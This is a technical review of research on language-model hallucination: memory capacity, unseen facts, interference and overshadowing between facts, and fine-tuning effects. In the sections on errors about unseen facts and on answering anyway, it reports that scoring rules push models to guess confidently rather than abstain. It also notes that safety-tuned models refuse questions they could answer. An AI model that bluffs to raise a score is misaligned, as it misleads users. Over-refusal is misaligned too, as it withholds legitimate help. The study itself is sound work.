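The KL divergence between the models' two score distributions was about 12 per cent above the minimum for the losses they reached. The divergence and the minimum both come from the same scores, so comparing them shows that the distributions had nearly the most efficient shape for those losses. It doesn't show that training used all the memory available in the weights. The excess was 12 to 20 per cent when 0.3 or 3 per cent of the possible strings were true, and 40 to 45 per cent when 30 per cent were true.

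Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). The model had to recognise 10,000 facts, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. In twelve runs, the KL divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum, with no clear difference between the two kinds of number.

The ISBN test gives little evidence about whether the theory covers facts with structure that a model can exploit. ISBNs aren't random, but the false ones also had real prefixes and valid check digits, so knowing the patterns could hardly help the model tell true from false.

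The LoRA adapters stored an average of 0.27 bits per trainable parameter at rank 2, or about 2.8 bits per fact, and 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4, or about 3.6 bits per fact. An optimal memory would accept about 14 per cent of falsehoods with 2.8 bits per fact and about 9 per cent with 3.6. Doubling the rank increased the stored information by only about a quarter. It also doubled the number of trainable parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of size.

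The theorem applies regardless of rank, so a full-rank matrix and a rank-2 matrix that each store 2 bits per fact are subject to the same limit. The circle from the first section can hold any number of facts at rank 2 if its coordinates are precise enough, but that precision takes bits. Lowering the rank can make this limit worse by leaving fewer parameters to carry information, but raising the rank doesn't remove the limit.

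### Errors about facts the model never saw

So far, the model has seen every true claim in training, and all other claims count as false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study errors that would occur even with unlimited memory, because the training text doesn't contain every fact. Their proof turns a model that generates statements into one that classifies them. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The test set for this classifier is half valid statements, drawn as in training, and half random errors. Then

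model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements whose probability is above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss. No classifier can recognise birthdays it has never seen, so a calibrated model must sometimes produce false ones.

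A method due to Alan Turing uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how much is missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model, trained only to predict text, should give a false birthday at least about 20 per cent of the time. The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version without prompts or the option to answer "I don't know".

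More memory wouldn't prevent these errors, because the missing birthdays aren't in the data. Guo and Li describe errors that occur even though their model has already been trained on every fact, so more data wouldn't prevent them.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that avoids it is a program that answers from a table and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain. The two accounts can both be right, because the program needs enough memory to record exactly which questions its table covers. A model with less memory can avoid falsehoods by abstaining more often, but it will then also abstain on some facts it was taught.

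Training after the base stage could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

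Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the less reliable version of each would score higher on a test that counts only right answers. A memory limit would also force this trade-off, but the experiment doesn't measure memory.

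### Unseen facts and poorly stored facts together

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine both causes of error in one bound. There are N questions, each with K possible answers, and the right answers are random. The model sees the answers to M questions and stores B bits about them. Its overall error rate is then at least

(M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

Here δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate on the seen questions when the model has r bits for each, and it reaches zero at log₂ K bits. The rest of the formula is the error from guessing on unseen questions. With ten possible answers, each fact takes 3.3 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the model spreads the same 160 bits over 500 facts, it gets at least 65 per cent of them wrong, compared with 90 per cent for guessing.

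This bound counts only the memory for the answers, which is 8.5 bits for a birthday, as above. It assumes the model is given the information about which questions it has seen, so the model doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar name. Without that information, the model needs more memory, because deciding whether a name is familiar is again a membership test.

Wang and colleagues tested the predictions by teaching Qwen3-8B random digits for invented names through LoRA adapters of different ranks. The table shows the model's error rate on the facts it was taught.

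| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts and fell with rank, as expected if higher rank provides more memory. But a fixed number of bits can't explain how much errors rose as facts were added. To get 88.2 per cent of 2,048 facts right, the rank-4 adapter had to store at least 5,000 bits. With 5,000 bits, the lowest possible error rate on 28,672 facts is about 73 per cent. The adapter's error rate was 88.4 per cent, which can be achieved with only about 60 bits.

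The adapter thus did worse than its demonstrated memory allowed, perhaps because the facts interfered with one another during training or because ten passes through the data were too few. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a proxy for memory and note that optimisation also affects the results. Another of their experiments points to a problem with retrieval. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 512 facts answered 3.5 per cent of questions wrongly when asked directly and 15.2 per cent when the questions were reworded, although the stored facts were the same.

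### Rules save memory but also use it

Real facts often follow from other facts, so a model has less to store. In another test, Wang and colleagues made each independent fact determine the answers to ten questions. For 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent when every answer was independent.

The rules also take memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* divides what a model retains from its training data into the rules, the facts that don't follow from them, and a record of which examples were in the training set. If total memory is limited, using more for one leaves less for the others. For example, 10,000 bits provide 10 bits for each of 1,000 independent facts, so a model that accepts all the facts must also accept at least 0.1 per cent of falsehoods. If the rules take up 4,000 bits, only 6 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rises to 1.6 per cent.

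The paper tests this with small transformers trained on facts such as "Alice's father is Bob" and rules such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". With the same number of training facts, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 made a model of a given size accept more false claims. Larger models were less affected. However, the threshold for accepting a claim was the score of the lowest-scoring true fact, so a single poorly learned fact could lower the threshold enough for the model to accept many false ones. The experiment also didn't measure how much memory the models used for rules and how much for facts.

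Guo and Li use the same competition to argue that the limit matters even for models with billions of parameters. Grammar and other general patterns reduce the training loss more than a rare fact does, so the model stores them first, and regularisation discourages memorising the rest. The theorem counts only the bits that a model devotes to a given set of facts, which may be far fewer than its parameters could hold. Guo and Li don't estimate that number for any deployed model, so their formula can't yet be used to predict how often a model will hallucinate.

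## Which facts pretrained models miss

Researchers can measure how many bits a model devotes to facts if they invent the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. For each person, they drew a gender, date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study and employer at random. With 67,200 possible dates, 300 universities, 263 employers and so on, the attributes amount to 47.6 bits per person. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies and calculated

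bits per parameter = N × (log₂ N₀ − L₁ + 47.6 − L₂) / P.

Here N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters, and N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million. L₁ and L₂ are the model's losses, in bits, on a person's name and attributes. Partly learned facts also count. Specifying an employer takes 8 bits, so a model that gives the right one a probability of 1/4, a loss of 2 bits, has stored 6. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so L₁ can't fall below log₂ N. With ten million people, each name therefore adds at most 4 bits.

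When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits, and a model with about 290 million parameters could learn them almost perfectly. Changing the depth or width, or removing all the MLPs, made little difference. *How much can language models memorize?* (2026) estimates a higher capacity for GPT-style models, about 3.6 bits per parameter, when the data contain nothing to generalise from.

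When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 100 appearances, unlike at 1,000, removing the MLPs lowered capacity further. Junk text in the training data could reduce capacity much more. When it made up seven-eighths of the text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful texts reduced the loss for facts seen 100 times from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

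At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than that. A model of this size may therefore miss an obscure fact because it appeared too rarely in the training data, even though the weights had room for it.

### The smallest transformer that can hold a list

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that learns a given list of facts completely. The facts were random triples with three relations, and every entity was a single token. They trained one-layer transformers for up to 40,000 passes through the list, searched widely for good training settings, and recorded the smallest width at which the right answer scored highest for every fact.

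| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the embeddings | Bits per parameter outside the embeddings | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Apart from an offset, the width grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected a power law. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest, but this depends on leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count. With all parameters included, the larger lists come to 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter, which is what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

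The embeddings must also hold most of the facts in the largest model, which has only about 4,600 other parameters. Even at 32 bits each, these could hold just 21 per cent of the 700,000 bits in the list. This agrees with experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues on trained embeddings, though most names in pretrained models span several tokens.

In another experiment, the number of facts stayed at 9,216 while the number of entities fell from 9,216 to 96 and the number of relations rose from 1 to 96. The embedding table had far fewer rows, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. Overall capacity changed much less, from about 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter.

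Some designs can store more than 2 bits per parameter, though. OLMo-3, a newer architecture, memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, which is about 2.7 bits per parameter even if the model has separate input and output embeddings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75, so a poorly tuned model can miss facts that it has room for.

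### Recall, model size and topic

People outside the developer usually don't know how often a fact appeared in a pretrained model's training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year and other details with the records it found. The quality score, from 0 to 1, is the result of that comparison multiplied by a rating of the reference's relevance.

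For 16 models with known sizes between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
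| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times as large raises its score as much as switching to a topic with about 1,650 times as many publications.

The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation in scores across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and topic adds 18. The unexplained 40 per cent is large enough to matter for any single prediction. In the third of cases with the highest predicted scores, predictions were typically off by about 0.2, and the scores of models of equal size but different training differed by up to 0.23. Within model families, size explained 74 to 94 per cent of the variation, but two of the four families had only three sizes.

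Citation counts show a similar pattern within topics. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model also recalled less famous papers.

Obscure topics remain difficult even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the fit.

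One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The others checked it against human ratings and found 94 per cent agreement. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. The study covers only references in English.

A broader test found a closer fit between accuracy and model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which explained 91 per cent of the variation. Part of this regularity comes from the choice of questions, because Li dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

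Li also compared models by release date. Newer models didn't know measurably more of these facts than older models of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning. Better training methods therefore seem to have done little to increase the number of rare facts that a model of a given size stores.

### What could produce this relation

Smith and colleagues explain their formula by superposition. Suppose that a model stores facts as roughly random vectors in n dimensions, so two facts typically overlap by 1/√n. Suppose also that a fact that appears f times in training has a signal of strength fᵇ. The model recalls it if

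fᵇ > 1/√n,

which means that f must exceed n^(−1/(2b)). More dimensions lower this cutoff. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), the number of facts above the cutoff grows as n^(1/(2ab)).

To relate this result to what they could measure, the researchers also assumed that the number of dimensions grows as a power of the number of parameters, and that the frequency of a topic's facts grows as a power of the number of works on it. The share of facts recalled is then a power of P times a power of S, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic function because it keeps the score between 0 and 1, and didn't derive it from superposition.

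The cutoff is also rough because it compares the signal with a single overlap, while cross-talk comes from many facts at once and common facts contribute more of it. In the frequency-weighted memory that Cabannes and colleagues studied, noise from the most common pairs determined which rarer pairs survived.

Overlap matters to the argument only because it sets the cutoff, the minimum frequency at which a fact is stored. Any mechanism that makes this cutoff fall as a power of model size P would give the same kind of formula. Li's explanation does this without superposition. In this explanation, a model of a given size can store a fixed number of bits, and it stores the most common facts first. If every fact takes the same number of bits, the number of facts stored grows in proportion to P, and the cutoff falls accordingly.

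Too little training could have a similar effect, since rarer facts take longer to learn under gradient descent even if no two facts overlap. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Tirumala and colleagues in which larger models memorised their training data faster, so size would help here too. Some papers on a small topic may also be missing from the training text, which would explain part of the effect of topic but not the effect of size.

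Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, don't settle the matter. Li found that total size predicted their factual knowledge better than the number of parameters in use, and Smith and colleagues found that these models' scores followed the general trend when plotted against total size. Smith and colleagues see this as consistent with superposition, but it would also follow from a budget of bits, since parameters not used for a given token can still store facts.

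Smith and colleagues write that their data are consistent with their account but don't rule out others. They suggest training models in which the frequency of a fact varies independently of model size. That would show whether frequency causes the difference, but not whether overlap does. Testing overlap would require comparing equally common facts to see whether a model misses more of those that lie close to others, as the margin formula of Garcia and colleagues predicts.

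### Removing the weights that few inputs share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) searched a pretrained model for weights that mainly serve memorisation. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss is highly curved in some directions, because a small change there ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look nearly flat when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that matter for many inputs stay curved.

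Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of the MLP matrices in OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They split each matrix into rank-1 pieces, each the outer product of one input direction and one output direction. Then, in three late layers, they kept the most curved pieces until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and afterwards 3.4 per cent. Other abilities suffered much less:

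| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The difference between the two kinds of factual question suggests that the edit damaged stored facts rather than the model's ability to understand questions. The damage also varied by relation. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. Merullo and colleagues conclude that rarer relations are more fragile, but they ranked the relations by how regularly an earlier OLMo model had encoded them, which only roughly matches how common they are.

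The result fits the idea that common facts rely on weights that many inputs share, while rare facts rely on weights that matter to few inputs. It doesn't show that rare facts are subject to more interference in the unedited model. A loss of rank can't explain the damage either, because the edited matrices kept their full rank. In the experiments on GPT-style models mentioned in the first section, deleting a matrix's weakest directions even improved factual recall. The two results needn't conflict, because the directions in those experiments were chosen by the size of the weights and not by their effect on the loss.

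### Not knowing and answering anyway

A gap in a model's knowledge leads to a false answer only if the model answers anyway. Smith and colleagues asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model that could recall only three had to make up seven or disobey the prompt. Their scores therefore can't show how often the same models would have answered "I don't know" if the prompt had allowed it.

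Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test that measures the two separately, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, reports accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly. It also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It includes both wrong guesses and answers that come from a stored false association.

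In October and November 2026, this rate ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) to 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's guessing didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. Wrong answers lower the net score, but refusals don't. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable was wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions, or more than half of those it didn't get right. A model that knew only 20 per cent of the answers but guessed on 8 per cent of the other questions would give about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, half as many as Fable. LFM3-1.7B,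 a much smaller model, guessed at that 8 per cent rate, one of the lowest on the list.

A model may have stored a fact even if it refuses to answer a question about it. Li found that refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points on questions it could otherwise answer, so Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds on what they have stored.

Developers can also change how often a model guesses without changing how much it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The company has since removed questions from the test that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing became more common again.

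## Which wrong answer comes out

If overlap in storage causes a false answer, the answer should belong to a fact whose cue resembles the question. For example, a model asked for the capital of Slovenia should wrongly answer Bratislava, the capital of Slovakia, more often than Lima. Other causes produce different errors. A memory with too few bits can accept falsehoods that resemble nothing it has stored. Skewed frequencies favour the most common answers in training, and errors due to ambiguous wording disappear when someone rewords the question. In practice these causes are hard to tell apart, because facts with similar cues often share words and topics too.

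*FactNet* (2026) reports a test of language models on 2,000 questions about dates, relations, quantities and places. Of the wrong answers, 34 per cent mixed up related entities that have similar names, 28 per cent gave a different date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24 per cent distorted a number. The other 14 per cent had no clear source. The first two types resemble the errors that overlapping storage should produce. But almost any wrong answer to a question about a date is another date, so these shares mean little unless we know what random errors would look like.

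Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, studied errors in three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They projected the MLPs' outputs at the subject's name through the unembedding matrix and checked whether the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in any layer. It did for 78 per cent of Llama 2's errors and 33 per cent of GPT-J's. They conclude that in these cases the model had retrieved the right answer but attention failed to select it. The test is lenient, because the right answer would pass about 28 per cent of the time if its ranks in Llama's 32 layers were random and independent.

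In the cases that passed, the subject's input embedding had an average dot product of 1.69 with the wrong answer and 1.17 with the right one. This is consistent with interference, but the same difference could appear if the wrong answers were simply common words. Comparing them with equally common words that the models didn't choose would help separate the two explanations.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models often confuse very similar scientists even when they correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. If the models have stored these facts, a lack of storage capacity is unlikely to be the cause. The paper attributes the errors to frequent associations that outweigh a detail in the prompt.

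### A common association displaces a rarer one

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this effect systematically in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one of their examples, a model names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" is so strongly associated with him that "singer" has too little influence on the answer.

To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens. A common group and a rare group of statements shared some of their words, but each group had its own distinguishing words and its own answer. The error rate R is the probability that the model gives the common answer to a rare prompt, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer to a common prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that

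R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀) and R = γ log(S/S₀),

where P is the number of common statements per rare one, L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part, and S is the number of parameters. The other letters are fitted constants. Each formula describes what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and S from 160 million to 13 billion. The formulas can't hold indefinitely, because a logarithm has no upper limit and a probability does.

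The researchers tested the constants from the random tokens by using them to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts and other tasks. The predictions were off by 8 per cent of the actual rate on average, or four percentage points for a rate of 50 per cent. The researchers also examined OLMo, whose training data are public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge.

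A shortage of bits can't easily explain these errors. Even if all 19.6 million training tokens were random, they would contain only about 300 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter, the largest Pythia model in the test could hold 5.6 billion bits. The error rate also rose with model size, whereas a shortage of bits or dimensions should hurt small models most.

However, cues can overlap even when there are enough dimensions, if the prompts share words. Suppose a linear memory represents each prompt as a sum of perpendicular word vectors, scaled to length 1. Two prompts that share six of their seven words then overlap by 6/7, or about 0.86, however wide the memory is. Suppose the memory stores, with equal weight, one rare statement and P common ones that share an answer, and each common prompt overlaps with the rare one by this amount. Given the rare prompt, the correct answer scores 1 and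 the common answer scores 0.86P, so the common answer scores higher whenever P is at least 2.

This calculation shows how frequency and shared wording can reinforce each other, but it doesn't explain why larger models did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress more and therefore apply common patterns too widely. Their mathematical argument bounds the error on common statements and doesn't directly predict errors on rare ones. Training on equally common statements with different amounts of shared wording would separate the effect of shared wording from that of frequency.

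The researchers could often recover the right answer without retraining. For example, when Qwen named Yoshua Bengio as a famous African machine learning researcher, the word "African" had too little influence on the answer. Their method masks a word with too little influence, then subtracts each answer's log-probability under the masked prompt from its log-probability under the full prompt. On a set of questions with this problem, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent, so the information needed for many of the right answers was already available to the model.

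Some of the examples concern reading more than memory. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50 per cent chance when the description was longer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose testing for errors that depend on wording by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible; otherwise, they treat it as either missing or inaccessible.

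The labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. But one right answer is enough to pass, so a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge. A model that guesses right 5 per cent of the time would pass in 40 per cent of cases after ten independent tries. Gemma answered the typical passing question correctly on only 17 per cent of paraphrases, and Llama on 13 per cent.

### Tracing a false answer to parts of the prompt

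Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, searched for the words that trigger a particular false answer. One of their prompts describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". The right continuation is Elvis Crespo, but OLMo-7B may write Elton John. Elton John wrote songs for *The Lion King*, and adding that the singer never watched the film makes the model more likely to name him, although this detail isn't evidence for him.

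They measure the link between a trigger s, which can be any set of words in their original order, and an answer o as

Ψ = log [P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears)].

If the triggers act independently, the log-probability of an answer is its usual value plus the sum of its links to all the triggers in the prompt. The model outputs a false answer when that answer's total exceeds the right one's.

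To find the strongest triggers, the researchers replaced random parts of each prompt and recorded when the false answer came back. They then kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled the gaps in four different ways and counted how often the false answer reappeared. The rate was 46.5 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5 per cent for OLMo-7B. When they chose the tokens with the best standard method instead, the rates were 19.8 per cent for Llama and 27.5 per cent for OLMo.

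These averages include numerical tasks, where the same wrong answer can easily recur by chance. On biographies, which are more informative, the false answer reappeared in 29 per cent of cases for Llama, against at most 4.9 per cent with the other methods. In another example, GPT-4o received a link to one paper but summarised another, the well-known paper on the Adam optimiser. It did the same when random text replaced everything except fragments of the link.

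The researchers also counted how often each trigger and its false answer appeared together in OLMo's training documents. The more often documents with the trigger also contained the false answer, the more reliably the trigger produced that answer, with a correlation of 0.72. The training data did contain these links, so they aren't spurious associations in the strict sense, but the model applied them to the wrong question.

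Skewed frequency is the best explanation here. In the paper's theory, different triggers have nearly perpendicular vectors, which leaves little cross-talk, and frequent triggers receive larger updates in training. But the correlation doesn't show why the model gave the false answer instead of the right one. A stronger test would be to retrain a model without the documents that contain both the trigger and the false answer. If the error persisted, overlap with other stored facts would be a more likely cause.

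### Questions surrounded by similar facts

Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Meaning* that any memory organised by meaning must suffer from interference. Part of their case is a short proof that a system that accepts every item whose dot product with a query exceeds a threshold must also accept any false item whose vector is a weighted average of accepted ones. The same averaging can keep a token from ever scoring highest in the output layer. In a test with lists of related words, a vector database accepted 58 per cent of the central words that were missing from the lists, such as "sleep". Qwen2.5-7B, which had the lists in its prompt and could check them, accepted none.

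To look for interference in Qwen's weights, the researchers asked Qwen the 14,267 questions in PopQA, which cover both famous and obscure entities. They counted similar items in Wikipedia using a separate model, BGE-large, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.4.

| Similar items in Wikipedia | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.113 |

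Most of the fall is between the first two groups. A perfect score is surprising for a model that gets at most about a quarter of the other questions right, and a handful of easy questions in the first group would be enough to produce it. The power law fitted to the groups explains only half of the variation.

Similar prompts could also explain the fall in accuracy. PopQA builds its questions from a fixed template for each relation, so a question about a film's director resembles thousands of articles about films. If such questions are harder than questions about capitals for any other reason, accuracy will fall as the number of similar items rises, even without interference. Popularity could have the same effect if topics with many similar items contain more obscure entities. The study's methods section describes no control for relation, template or popularity.

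The measure of similarity is also loose. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers needed a cosine threshold of 0.864 in BGE-large to keep unrelated words out. BGE's vectors may also differ from the cues Qwen uses internally.

Qwen gave wrong answers of the right category at a reported rate of 69 per cent. Ray Barman and colleagues attribute this to several stored associations becoming active at once, though they warn that their definition fits language models imperfectly. A model that had stored only the relation would make the same kind of error, by naming some director for every film.

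The result is therefore compatible with low rank, limited bits, skewed frequency and similar wording. A better test would compare equally popular subjects within one template and measure similarity in Qwen's own vectors. If interference is the cause, the wrong answers should belong to close neighbours more often than to equally common entities further away. The researchers disclose a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.

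### New facts with familiar-looking names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) controlled the similarity of facts directly. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. One version used names that combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other used random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both versions. But its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million realistic names, and by about 4 points after it learned a million identifiers.

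Two intermediate versions mixed realistic names with pieces of identifiers. The table shows the effect of 10,000 new facts in each version.

| New names | Average cosine with real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

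The number of facts, the question and the possible answers were the same in each version, so neither limited capacity nor frequency easily explains the difference. Another experiment suggests that the model had enough capacity. When it learned 8,000 real but unfamiliar facts, it lost about 15 points on facts it already knew. When training penalized changes to its output probabilities, it lost only about 2 points and learned almost as many new facts.

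Kaplan and colleagues explain the losses with a linear associative memory, in which training on a new fact disturbs old ones through overlapping cues, as editing does. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece should therefore push the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. This predicts a specific wrong answer, but the accuracy figures only measure how often the model lost the right one. Counting how often its answer for Milan changes to the country of Milan's closest new neighbour would test the prediction.

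In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one. If we approximate the mean squared overlap by squaring the average cosines in the table, the total is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 realistic names. By this estimate, the identifiers should cause more forgetting than the names, but they caused less. Much of the identifiers' average cosine of 0.45 is probably similarity that nearly all inputs share. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

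The formula also predicts less forgetting in wider models. In the experiment with real facts, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points, somewhat less than the small one, but the models differ in more than width. The experiment is good evidence that cues overlap. Showing that low rank causes the overlap would require comparing models that differ only in width.

Training on a single new text can also cause wrong answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, and the model then wrote that polluted water can be vermilion. Across 1,320 such texts, the new word spread mainly to questions on the same theme, such as colours. It spread most when, before training, the model had given the word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in that text. One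 text takes up almost no capacity, so recent training and the similarity between the text and the questions are more likely causes than a lack of capacity. Teaching the same word in texts that don't resemble the test questions would help to separate these two causes.

### Replacing attention

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. Both families learned from the same data with the same tokenizer.

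On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of mostly obscure facts, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models each got 3 right. Sadi and colleagues conclude that replacing attention leaves recall unchanged, but note that scores this close to zero can't rule out a smaller effect. With 3 out of 200 correct, a model's true accuracy could be from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent.

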